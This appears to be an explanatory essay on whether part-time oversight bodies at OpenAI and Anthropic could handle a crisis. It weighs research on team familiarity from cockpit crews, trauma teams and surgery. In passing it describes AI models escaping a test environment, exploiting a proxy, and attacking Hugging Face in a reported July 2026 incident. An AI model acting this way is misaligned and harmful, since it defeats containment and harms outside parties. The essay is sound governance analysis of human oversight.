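# Can part-time oversight bodies whose members barely know each other act competently in a crisis at an AI company?

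## Who oversees AI developers, and what a crisis would ask of them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Both have given legal power over the company to people who do not work there, who serve as outside directors, safety committee members or trustees. Depending on their role, they can replace directors or stop the release of a model. Nearly all of them serve part-time while running other companies, teaching or heading charities, and they meet periodically to consider what management has told them.

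Most corporate boards work part-time, and for most business that is enough. In an emergency, however, members must take in bad news quickly, argue about it and agree on an answer, perhaps at night and by telephone, with colleagues whose thinking they hardly know. Researchers who study cockpit crews and hospital teams have found that people who have worked together before usually perform better under stress. If the same holds for boards, an oversight body whose members have done little work together, and none under pressure, may fail in the kind of crisis it exists to handle. Whether that worry is justified depends on who the members are, what powers they have, and what kind of crisis they face.

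### OpenAI's foundation, company and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and put its commercial work into a subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary, OpenAI Group, is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to a stated mission as well as to its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. It held 26% of the company's equity at the restructuring, but its control comes from special voting rights.

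In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (chair), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Two banking chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), bringing the total to eleven. Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, so the charity's directors are mostly supervising themselves. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend the company's board as observers without a vote.

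The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. OpenAI formed it in May 2024, with Taylor as its leader and Altman and five of the company's technical and policy staff among its members (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter joined the board and the committee that August (OpenAI, 2024). A month later, OpenAI declared in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC was an independent oversight committee with Kolter as its chair, and Altman left it. The membership then stayed the same for two years, until Christiano joined.

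| Member | On the committee since | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 28 May 2024 | Chief executive of Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | 28 May 2024 | Lawyer, formerly general counsel of Sony; chairs nonprofit boards |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command; founded a security institute at Vanderbilt University |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | 8 August 2024 | Directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University |
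| Paul Christiano | 9 September 2026 | Senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The committee's powers rest on agreements with California and Delaware. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and these two let OpenAI restructure only on conditions. The most detailed agreement is a memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit, under which the SSC oversees safety and security practices across the whole enterprise in developing and deploying models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even when a model has stayed within the company's own risk thresholds. On these matters, directors may consider only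 the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains matching terms. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...*, that the agreements largely confirmed what the committee could already do.

These powers are strong on paper but have some gaps in a crisis. The memorandum is most explicit about releases. A model that does damage inside the company, during training or testing, presumably falls under the approval right, but neither that contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security" in these clauses. The right to information is also narrower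 than it looks. The chair receives what management regularly shares with the company's board, plus any further safety information it gives that board, so the clause doesn't entitle the chair to anything management hasn't told the board. The memorandum also sets no deadline for reporting an incident to the committee. The unpublished contract may address these gaps.

Staff are another weak point. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore probably have its own staff if the board insisted. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone for oversight, although it had hired several people to give away money.

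Christiano's appointment a little later that month gave the committee a second member who can question the company's researchers as a fellow specialist. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In his government post, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all evaluations of models.

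Christiano's arrival is also relevant to a promise OpenAI made to Delaware and California. Delaware's terms require that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the company's board. With Christiano, there are two. California's memorandum refers to one "current" Foundation director besides the chair. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so whether he satisfies that clause depends on whether "current" means at the time of signing.

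### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic lets independent trustees elect directors, but it has no outside committee with a comparable right to stop a release. The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in September 2023. The number of directors they can elect grew in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but only by a large supermajority.

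In a crisis that lasts a few days, Anthropic's board would be the body to act. The trustees could replace directors who handled the crisis badly, but they could not easily manage it themselves. The trust chose Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, for the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. They serve alongside full-time Anthropic executives, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

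The first five trustees all had demanding jobs elsewhere, running a think tank, charities and a research centre. Two of them, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and Christiano, resigned within eight months. Christiano left for the US AI Safety Institute and has now served on oversight bodies at both companies.

### The people on shift

None of these bodies would be the first to deal with a failure. Every large developer has staff who watch its systems, investigate alarms and shut things down. OpenAI, for example, wrote in 2024 about adding people to "around-the-clock security operations teams". These incident-response staff work full-time and have direct access to logs and machines. The SSC instead relies on briefings from company leaders about the safety evaluations of major releases and on regular reports about how models behave after release, so it learns about events secondhand and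 later.

This difference affects how far the research on teams applies. An incident-response group is what psychologists call an action team, a group of specialists who must coordinate immediately on an urgent task, as a trauma team does. A committee that reviews a document and votes at a scheduled meeting is usually not an action team. Findings about cockpit crews therefore apply fairly naturally to the engineers on shift. They apply less naturally to the directors above them, and how much less depends on the time available.

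### Three kinds of crisis

In a technical incident, a company has minutes to days to respond. A model might get out of its test environment, an intruder might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a product might turn out to be helping criminals. OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over a single weekend in July 2026. A part-time committee cannot contain an incident like that and should not try. Its work starts once containment is under way, when it must decide whether to suspend the activity that caused the incident, whom to tell, and, most importantly, when to let the activity resume. The committee can probably help most with the decision to resume, since that can nearly always wait for a meeting.

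A committee deciding whether to delay or halt a model has days to weeks. Management has a launch date in mind, and the evaluators have found something worrying or have not finished looking. The pressure is commercial, since rivals are shipping, customers are waiting, and each further week of testing costs the company an amount it can calculate. The committee has time to ask for more data and consider the answer overnight. OpenAI's restructuring terms fit this kind of crisis best, and the SSC has some practice with it. Kolter testified in 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay.

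In a leadership dispute, the board has days to act, sometimes less. When the directors lose confidence in the chief executive, or the chief executive tries to replace some of them, staff, investors and reporters begin to take sides within hours. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within the week. The full board has to handle such a dispute, rather than a safety committee, because hiring and firing top executives is the board's job. In the other two kinds of crisis, the directors can rely on the company's managers for facts, drafts and legal advice, but here the managers are a party to the dispute. For a few days the directors have to work as an action team without the managers' help.

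One kind of crisis can turn into another. An incident on a Friday may lead to a decision the next week about whether to halt a model, and then to a dispute about who runs the company if the chief executive resists the halt.

### What would count as competence

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an oversight body acted well. A committee may approve a dangerous model that happens to do no harm, or stop one for good reasons that later prove mistaken. Examining where the body's process can go wrong is more useful, and five tests cover most of those points.

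1. The body learns of the problem in time. The warning has to get from whoever notices it to people with the authority to act, while there is still something to decide.
2. It understands what it is told. A director can hear that a model has "exploited a proxy" and come away with no idea that the matter is serious.
3. It decides in time. Putting off a decision can be right, but then the body should have chosen to wait and not merely failed to agree.
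4. Others carry the decision out. An order to halt achieves nothing if managers reinterpret it, or if staff and investors can force the body to take it back.
5. It decides well on what it could know. That means judging the decision by the evidence within the body's reach at the time, including evidence it could have had by asking, and by the purpose it serves. For OpenAI's directors on a safety question, that purpose is by law the mission alone.

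A body has to pass all five tests. If, for illustration, it had a 90% chance of passing each one and the chances were independent, it would pass all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The chances are surely not independent, since a board that learns late will usually also decide late, but excelling on one test still cannot make up for failing another.

Knowing each other should help members most in understanding the crisis, deciding in time and deciding well, because they do these things together. Learning of the crisis in time and having the decision carried out depend largely on people outside the oversight body.

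### How well do they know each other?

Team familiarity is how much the members of a group have worked with one another before. The usual measure is an average over pairs. Count the past joint tasks of every pair of members, add up the counts, and divide by the number of pairs, which for a group of N people is N(N − 1)/2:

familiarity = (sum of past joint tasks over all pairs) ÷ (N(N − 1)/2)

A committee of four has 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. Adding a fifth member makes 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, of which 4 are new. If each of the old pairs had done twenty tasks together and the newcomer has done none with anybody, the average number of shared tasks per pair drops from 20 to (6 × 20) / 10 = 12. The group's measured familiarity falls by 40%, even though the original four know each other as well as before. Replacing one of the four with a newcomer reduces it by half, because 3 of the 6 pairs are then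 new.

The measure is crude. It counts a routine meeting the same as a weekend spent working through a crisis together. It leaves out ties to people outside the group, such as those Christiano may have kept from his four years on OpenAI's staff. It also leaves out members' individual experience, which is considerable on the SSC but doesn't mean they have handled an emergency together. Seligman dealt with the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and Nakasone ran the US military's cyber operations.

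OpenAI does not publish how often the SSC meets or for how long, so any figure for its members' time together is a guess. The four longer-serving members have overlapped since 8 August 2024, which is 28 months, or 121 weeks, as of early December 2026. Christiano has overlapped with them for about twelve weeks. The table gives the hours of committee meetings that each pair has shared under three assumptions, assuming full attendance in each case.

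| Assumed meetings | Each pair among the first four | Christiano with each of them | Average over all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours every second month | 28 hours | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Three hours every month | 84 hours | 9 hours | 54 hours |
| Two hours every week | 242 hours | 24 hours | 155 hours |

The middle row seems the most plausible for an ordinary period, at about two working weeks spread over more than two years. It leaves out the 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2024, meetings of the full board, telephone calls, and any extra work that followed the incident of July 2026. Doubling the figure to allow for these gives roughly 170 hours per pair, or four working weeks. Two engineers who spend ten hours a week on shared work would reach that total in about four months.

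"Near-strangers" is too strong for D'Angelo, Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman. They have reviewed many models together and have told the company to wait more than once, so they have worked together under at least some pressure. They are better described as colleagues with little practice, mostly in reviewing releases, the slowest of the three kinds of crisis. The term does fit Christiano's relationship with each of the four, though less so each month.

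The description of members who barely know each other fits the full board better than the committee within it. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven directors, only 28 had served together before July 2026. The other 27, almost half, have served together for less than six months. D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and the full board, not the more settled committee, would handle another leadership dispute.

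## First view: people who have not worked together do worse under stress

On one view, having so many new pairs on OpenAI's full board is a serious weakness. The argument runs like this:

1. Stress leaves a group less time to coordinate out loud. In a calm week members can explain themselves, agree who does what and clear up misunderstandings. In an emergency they have to guess at much of this.
2. People who have worked together guess better. They know who knows what, they can predict how the others will react, and they are readier to tell a colleague that he is wrong.
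3. Members of part-time oversight bodies have done little work together, and almost none of it in an emergency.
4. So in an emergency they will be slower than they should be, or mistaken.

Suppose the chair of a safety committee learns on a Saturday night that a model has escaped its test environment and that managers want to resume training on Monday. If she knows her colleagues well, she knows that one will refuse to vote without seeing the logs and another goes quiet when he disagrees, so she can send the logs at once and ask the quiet one directly what he thinks. If she barely knows them, she only finds these things out during the committee's call or after it.

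The third premise is true of some bodies and only partly true of others, as the membership of OpenAI's committees shows. Most of the research is about the second premise, and nearly all of it studies people whose work is very different from a board's.

### Knowing who knows what

A group's transactive memory is its members' shared knowledge of who knows what. *Varied Experience, Team Familiarity, and Learning* (Staats, Gino and Pisano, 2009) traces the idea to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work in the 1980s. Members first learn what each is good at by watching each other work. Until then, they judge expertise by poor signals, such as a job title or a confident manner. They then specialise, each keeping up with one field and leaving the rest to others. They send new information and questions to the person who covers that field. Finally, they act on that person's answers without checking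 them, because they have seen that person be right before.

In an emergency, the group saves time on the later steps because nobody has to ask around for an expert or repeat the expert's work. Published biographies can help an oversight body with some of the early work. Anyone on OpenAI's SSC can see that a question about an intruder should go to Nakasone and a question about a model's behaviour to Kolter or Christiano. Biographies help much less with the last step. A director who has never seen a colleague's judgement tested may want a second opinion, and getting one on a Saturday night could take hours.

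Linda Argote of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues studied transactive memory in hospital trauma teams. As Miller reports in *Shared Experience in Trauma Teams Links Directly to Improved Patient Outcomes*, they analysed 121 video recordings of real resuscitations at one trauma centre and tracked the patients' outcomes. Teams whose members had worked together more had stronger transactive memory. Patients of teams with strong transactive memory spent on average 1.9 fewer days in intensive care and 3.3 fewer days in hospital than those of teams with weak transactive memory. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the severity of the patients' injuries, the size of the team, its members' individual experience and how busy the emergency department was.

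This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because the teams had only minutes to act and the researchers examined a mechanism as well as a result. But it comes from a single hospital, and the teams were not randomly assigned. Cause and effect could also be partly reversed, because a team probably looks calmer and better coordinated on film when its patient responds well to treatment, and that patient goes home early whoever is on duty. Adjusting for the severity of the injuries removes some of this problem but perhaps not all. Comparing teams with strong and weak transactive memory also doesn't show how many shared cases a team needs to get from weak to strong, whether in a hospital or on a board.

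### The confidence to speak up

Knowing whom to ask helps little if that person doesn't speak up. Staats and colleagues therefore looked at psychological safety, which the management scholar Amy Edmondson defined as a belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Working together might build this belief in several ways. People tend to come to like those they see often, so they take criticism from them better. They also learn how colleagues react, which makes objecting less risky, and they listen more readily to people they already know.

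To test this, Staats and colleagues had 72 students play computer games repeatedly in teams of three. They varied whether team-mates had worked together before, while holding constant how much practice they had at the task. The familiar teams improved faster, and their greater psychological safety accounted statistically for all of this advantage. Because the experimenters decided which teams were familiar, good players choosing each other can't explain the result. But the students were under no serious pressure, and they improved over many rounds, while a board may get only one attempt.

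Staats and colleagues also suspected that a group can use its members' varied experience only if they know each other well enough to pool it. They pointed to an earlier study of pizza shops, where staff turnover was around 300% a year and varied experience brought no measurable benefit. Oversight bodies recruit people with varied experience, such as a general, a lawyer and a computer scientist. If this explanation is right, the members can't use much of that variety until they have worked together for a while.

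*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the US National Transportation Safety Board had faulted the crew. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to catch or challenge someone else's mistake. The mistake that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to change a course of action, for instance by continuing a landing approach that he should have abandoned. A committee makes much the same mistake when its chair lets a launch go ahead and nobody objects. Unfamiliarity isn't the only possible reason for the crews' silence, though. Of the 32 first officers whose length of service the investigators knew, 17 were in their first year in the job, and a junior pilot may hesitate to correct even a captain he knows well.

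### Accidents on the first day together

The NTSB study is also the source of the figure that people who write about teams quote most often, that 73% of the accidents happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together. ERE, a recruitment trade site, cites the figure without comparing it with ordinary flights and concludes that new flight crews "really suck".

The 73% is 11 accidents out of 15. The investigators had no record of whether the other 22 accidents happened on the pilots' first day together, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% (if none did) to 89% (if all did).

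Even an exact figure would mean little without a base rate, which here is the share of all flying that crews do on their first day together. If that share were also 73%, first days would be no more dangerous than any others. The usual way to make the comparison is an odds ratio. Where *p* is the share of flying done on first days,

odds ratio = (accidents on first days ÷ accidents on later days) ÷ (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = (11 ÷ 4) ÷ (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

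Here the ratio is the accident rate on first days divided by the rate on later days. If crews do 40% of their flying on first days, the ratio is 2.75 ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about 4.1. If they do 60%, it is 2.75 ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 1.8.

The NTSB investigators knew they needed a base rate and tried to estimate one roughly. They asked four airlines how long, on average, a captain and first officer stayed paired during a randomly chosen month of 1993, but only two could answer in days. If pairs stay together for *n* days on average, about 1/*n* of the days they fly are first days together.

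| Share of flying on first days | Where the share comes from | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | A major airline in 1993 (pairs lasted about 15 days) | 38 |
| 30.3% | A small passenger airline in 1993 (about 3.3 days) | 6.3 |
| 40% | Assumption | 4.1 |
| 60% | Assumption | 1.8 |
| 73% | Assumption | 1.0 |

So the same 11 accidents could mean that first days are 38 times as dangerous as later ones or just under twice as dangerous. Data from two airlines in one month of 1993 are a weak guide to an industry over the preceding fifteen years. The accident sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 15 runs from 45% to 92%. If the base rate is 60%, the lower end of that range would mean that first days are safer than later ones.

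Data on pilots' first flights together give somewhat firmer evidence. Seven of the 16 accidents with data (44%) happened on such a flight. All four airlines could supply a base rate, and first flights together made up between 2.8% and 10.5% of their flights, which gives odds ratios between about 7 and 27. It therefore seems likely that pilots' first flight together is more dangerous than later ones, though how much more is unknown.

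Later accidents weaken the case again. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* (Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues) covered 1991 to 2010 and included accidents in which investigators had not faulted the pilots, which can serve as a rough control group. If unfamiliarity causes crew errors, first days should be more common among accidents in which pilots were at fault than among those due only to machinery, weather or other people. Boss and colleagues found no such difference (p = 0.923). Overall, 25 of 46 accidents (54%) happened on a first day. Using 54% as the base rate for the older NTSB figure gives an odds ratio of about 2.3. The control group had 16 accidents at most, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Boss and colleagues nevertheless concluded that less familiar crews had higher accident rates, on the ground that most accidents happened on first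 days, but this doesn't follow without figures for ordinary flights.

### The tired crews that flew better

Researchers at NASA came upon the other well-known aviation result while studying fatigue. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986), in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, had 20 volunteer airline crews fly a realistic simulator flight in which a mechanical fault sharply raised the workload partway through. Half the crews flew it two or three hours after finishing a three-day run of short flights, and the other half flew it after at least three days off. The crews who had just finished their run were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated them significantly better, and they talked to each other more.

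The blog Isegoria quotes the researchers' explanation that most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying as a team, while most of the rested ones had not. When the researchers sorted the crews again by whether the pilots had recently flown together, they found that this mattered far more than fatigue. In particular, the familiar crews made fewer serious errors.

This study supports the first view better than the accident figures do, because every crew faced the same emergency and the result doesn't depend on base rates. Three days together also seem to have been enough, which is encouraging. But the researchers had only 20 crews, which they had sorted by fatigue, and they compared familiar with unfamiliar crews only as an afterthought. The pilots who had just worked for three days were also more in practice than those returning from a break, and with so few crews it is hard to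 tell whether familiarity or recent practice explains the result.

A later simulator study, *Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996), is evidence against this view. It compared how nine US Air Force tanker crews that always flew together and eight that had formed for a short time handled an in-flight emergency. The fixed crews made more minor errors (4.4 per mission against 2.6), and there was no difference in major ones. Barker and colleagues suggested that crews may decline when their members become too familiar. Another possible explanation is that clear roles and drilled procedures largely made up for the newly formed crews' lack of acquaintance. Both explanations are uncertain because the study covered only 17 crews.

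### Surgeons, assistants and programmers

*The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant* (Stelzl, Polazzi and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,546 operations by 1,109 pairs of surgeons and assistants at four French university hospitals. Over a pair's first 15 operations together, the share of patients who had a serious adverse event within 30 days fell from 23.0% to 16.5%. Unplanned repeat operations fell from 8.8% to 5.2%. Deaths fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, but that trend was not statistically significant.

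People cite this study to show that most of the gain comes early, which may well be right, but the early gains are partly built into the model. Stelzl and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve, which assumes that each doubling of joint experience has the same effect on the odds, so going from one operation to two counts for as much as going from eight to sixteen. They also left out pairs with more than 50 operations together, as Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"*. The study therefore could not detect any levelling off or decline among very familiar pairs, which Barker and colleagues suspected.

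A surgeon and an assistant do much the same manual work each time and can see within hours whether it went well, but a committee may wait years to learn whether it was right to approve a model, and may never learn. If committee meetings were like operations, fifteen would be an encouraging number. At one meeting a month, the SSC's four longer-serving members would have had 28 together by now, and Christiano three with each of them. At one every second month, the figures would be 14 and one.

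*Surgical teams with more experience working together associated with fewer patient complications* (Zou, 2025) reports that Canadian researchers found a similar pattern among surgeons and anaesthetists. The odds of complications after high-risk surgery were lower when the two knew each other better.

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied office work at an Indian software company. ERE reports, in figures that appear to come from this study, that teams that had been together longer had 19% fewer bugs and strayed 30% less from their budgets. ERE doesn't specify how much longer, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Programming resembles a committee's work more than surgery does, because it consists largely of exchanging knowledge and making judgements, but programmers do it over months and mostly without an emergency.

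### Do good teams stay together because they are good?

Apart from the students' games and the simulator studies, all of this evidence is observational. Researchers recorded who worked together and how things went, but did not assign the teams. Surgeons ask for assistants they rate highly, managers break up teams that fail, and weak staff leave. So familiar teams may do better even if familiarity itself has no effect.

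An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose good surgical pairs have serious adverse events in 15% of operations and poor pairs in 25%, however often they have worked together. Suppose also that 30% of new pairs are good, but 80% of long-standing pairs are, because surgeons drop the assistants they don't like. New pairs will then have adverse events in 22% of operations (0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25%) and long-standing pairs in 17% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 25%). This difference is most of the drop that Stelzl and colleagues found, even though nobody in the example has learned anything from working together. Sheng and colleagues raise the related possibility that hospitals give familiar pairs easier cases. Stelzl and colleagues did adjust for differences between cases, but could do so only for those the hospitals had recorded.

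Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, tackled the problem directly, using 33,374 operations at one American hospital. They drew a diagram of everything they thought influenced how long an operation takes, with arrows from causes to effects. A nurse manager there chose the nurses for each case, and her choices affected both how familiar a team was and how good it was. The diagram implied that the way to remove this distortion was to account for who was in the room. They therefore fitted an equation of this form:

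length of operation = a baseline for each staff member + *b*₁ × (surgeon–scrub nurse familiarity) + *b*₂ × (surgeon–circulating nurse familiarity) + *b*₃ × (familiarity between the two nurses)

The researchers measured familiarity as the number of operations a pair had done together in the previous six months. They adjusted both this number and the length of the operation relative to other operations of the same type. Each person also has their own baseline, so the effect of a fast surgeon or a skilled nurse is not mistaken for an effect of familiarity. The analysis roughly compares the same people at times when they had worked together more and less.

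An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity between the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments, shortened an operation by 1.9 to 3.7 minutes. The surgeon's familiarity with the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, had a weaker effect, and how well the two nurses knew each other had no significant effect. So familiarity appears to help even after allowing for the tendency of good staff to work together, though only by minutes, and a shorter operation is not necessarily safer. The result is causal only if the diagram is right, which the data can't fully settle. Baselines also capture only what stays the same about a person, so a nurse who improves over the years while working mostly with one surgeon could still make their familiarity look more useful than it is.

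Familiarity seemed to matter most between the two people who work most closely together, so an average across every pair on an oversight committee may not show how well the most important pair know each other. In a technical incident, that pair could be the committee's chair and the company's head of safety, who is not a committee member.

### From the operating theatre to the boardroom

The first view is about stress, and the surgical literature offers less evidence on this than its size suggests. *Operating room organization and surgical performance* (Pasquer, Ducarroz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 76 studies of how operating rooms work, 15 of them on team stability. Stable teams tended to be faster and have fewer complications. But 88% of the 76 studies were observational, and Pasquer and colleagues judged the evidence scarce and of poor quality. Fifty-nine studies dealt with planned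 operations and only three with emergencies. Familiarity may matter more under pressure. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues cite a study of heart surgery by Avgerinos and Gokpinar (2017) in which it helped most in complex conditions. Emergency departments facing an unfamiliar kind of crisis are a harder test, and past joint work seems to help less there.

The evidence from trauma teams, simulator crews and surgical pairs makes the second premise more likely than not for people who must act together within minutes or hours. The effect is probably smaller than the well-known figures, and much of the benefit of working together may come in the first few days or the first dozen or so joint tasks. If the same is true of directors, the danger is greatest when they have never worked together, and a modest amount of joint work would remove much of it.

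The argument applies best to a leadership dispute, because the directors then have to work as an action team themselves. It applies much less well to a release decision, because members who have two weeks to explain their doubts don't have to guess what their colleagues are thinking.

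## Second view: clear roles and drilled procedures can replace acquaintance

Airlines form new crews every day, even though a first flight together is probably riskier than later ones. Barker and colleagues note that most airline and military transport crews stay together only briefly. Two pilots often meet for the first time while preparing for a flight, and nearly all of these flights land safely. Hospitals similarly run emergency departments with whichever doctors and nurses are on shift.

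People who hold the second view take airline crews as their main evidence. Knowing your colleagues helps in an emergency because you can predict what they will do, but training can make people predictable too. A captain doesn't need to have met the first officer to know who will fly and who will work the radio, because both learned the same division of labour. On this view, directors who hardly know each other could act well in a crisis if their roles and procedures were as clear as a pilot's. That would be useful because a company can write a procedure in a few weeks, while directors rarely face a crisis in which they could practise working together.

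The airlines' safety record shows that crews of strangers can be good enough, though familiar crews might be safer still. An oversight body only needs to be good enough, so it matters how these crews manage it and whether a board could copy them.

### Knowing the role instead of the person

Role-based coordination means working together by knowing what each role does, without knowing the person who fills it. Valentine (2018), in *When Equity Seems Unfair*, gives the example of film crews. People who have never met can start work as soon as they arrive on set, because the industry has taught all of them what a gaffer and a grip do and what each needs from the other. Roles can partly replace transactive memory. A nurse who needs a prescription can go to the doctor without first learning which of her colleagues is good at prescribing.

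American fire services have applied the idea to command. Under the incident command system, which fire agencies in California developed in the 1970s after a disastrous wildfire season, the captain of the first unit to arrive takes charge, and everyone who comes later knows this without discussing it. The commander assigns the other jobs, such as operations, planning and logistics, as people arrive. Firefighters also do a "size-up", a quick exchange about the time of day, the wind, the traffic and the type of building. They still improvise a great deal, but they already know who may decide. A safety committee whose chair is on a long flight when a crisis begins could lose hours working that out.

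Many technology companies already handle outages this way, with an on-call engineer as incident commander. So this part of the second view probably applies to the staff who would respond first to a failure at an AI company.

### Trust without a history

Strangers also have to rely on each other's work before they have any evidence that it is good. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) called the solution swift trust in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*. Members of a temporary group have no time to build trust from experience, so they base it on each other's roles, trusting the anaesthetist because she is an anaesthetist. They then behave as if the trust were justified, which encourages the others to live up to it.

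Meyerson and colleagues proposed that trust should form faster when people deal with each other according to their roles, come from a small pool of workers, and are more vulnerable to one another. It should suffer when roles blur or people behave inconsistently with them. The AI safety world is a small pool, as Christiano's service on oversight bodies at both OpenAI and Anthropic suggests, so its members have reputations to protect. But OpenAI's roles are blurred, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

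These were theoretical propositions. Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, tested seven possible sources of swift trust in a survey of 172 project managers. How the team was put together mattered most. Information about people's reputations and institutional credentials had much weaker effects, and what members did to build trust, including acting as if it already existed, hardly mattered. If this carries over to boards, directors' distinguished former posts will do less to make them trust each other than the companies that recruit them might hope. The survey measured trust, however, and people who trust each other can still decide badly. Jonathan Miles proposed in a dissertation that teams with high trust at the start can fall behind teams that build it slowly. The danger for a safety committee is that four members may defer to the fifth because of a job title,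 on a question outside that job's expertise.

### Team scaffolds

Clear roles don't guarantee good coordination. In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) studied the emergency department of a hospital they called City Hospital. Everyone there knew what nurses, residents (junior doctors) and attendings (senior doctors) were supposed to do, yet the department performed so badly that a national benchmarking group considered it an outlier. Patients' charts lay on a counter. Whichever nurse was free took a chart, did the nursing work and put it back for whichever resident was free, who later put it back for an attending. Staff said afterwards that they often hadn't known who else was treating their patient or where to find those colleagues.

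The hospital then divided the department into four pods. Each had its own beds and computers behind a counter, and a staff of one attending physician, one or two less senior doctors and usually three nurses. New patients went to the pods in turn, and each pod was responsible for its own queue. Staff joined a pod more or less at random for each shift, and a pod's entire staff could be replaced within five hours. Some people introduced themselves only after working side by side for an hour.

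Valentine and Edmondson call this structure a team scaffold: a small set of roles with a boundary around them and joint responsibility for a whole task. People know whom to ask because of the boundary, and they have a reason to follow up with each other because they share a queue. One nurse said that before the pods she had to cross the department "and be all timid" to approach a doctor. Another said that with the pods she could ask where her doctor was and expect him to answer to her.

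Patients' average stay fell from around eight hours to about five, even though the department treated 321 patients a day after the change, up from 251. The number of staff rose from 75 to 81, and deaths in the department did not increase.

But part of the improvement may have come from other changes. The hospital also standardised procedures, added computer alerts and had everyone work at least one shift in a training pod, and stays began to shorten when the training started. The department also began as an outlier, so it had unusual room to improve. And the pods made people work more with the same colleagues. The average staff member had 17 partners a day before the change and 13 after it, and shared slightly more patients with each. Valentine and Edmondson estimate that having fewer partners accounted for 38% of the gain. So the pods may have worked partly by building familiarity over a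 few hours, not only by substituting for it.

Valentine later compared four emergency departments that all used pods with the same roles, and found good coordination in only two. Coordination depended on how the departments shared out patients. Where staff could avoid their share, their colleagues suspected them of doing so, stuck to their own duties and stopped helping. Where every pod received exactly the same number of patients, people complained of the stress but helped each other. A part-time committee could have the same problem. If one member spends a weekend reading 200 pages of test results and suspects that the others read only the summary, she may not read the full results next time.

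### Crew training and the first minutes together

Since around 1980, airlines have taught pilots to work as a crew as well as to fly, in training usually called crew resource management. Pilots learn to divide up the work aloud, say what they notice, question a captain who seems to be making a mistake, and acknowledge instructions. Because every pilot at an airline learns the same habits, two strangers can use them on their first day together.

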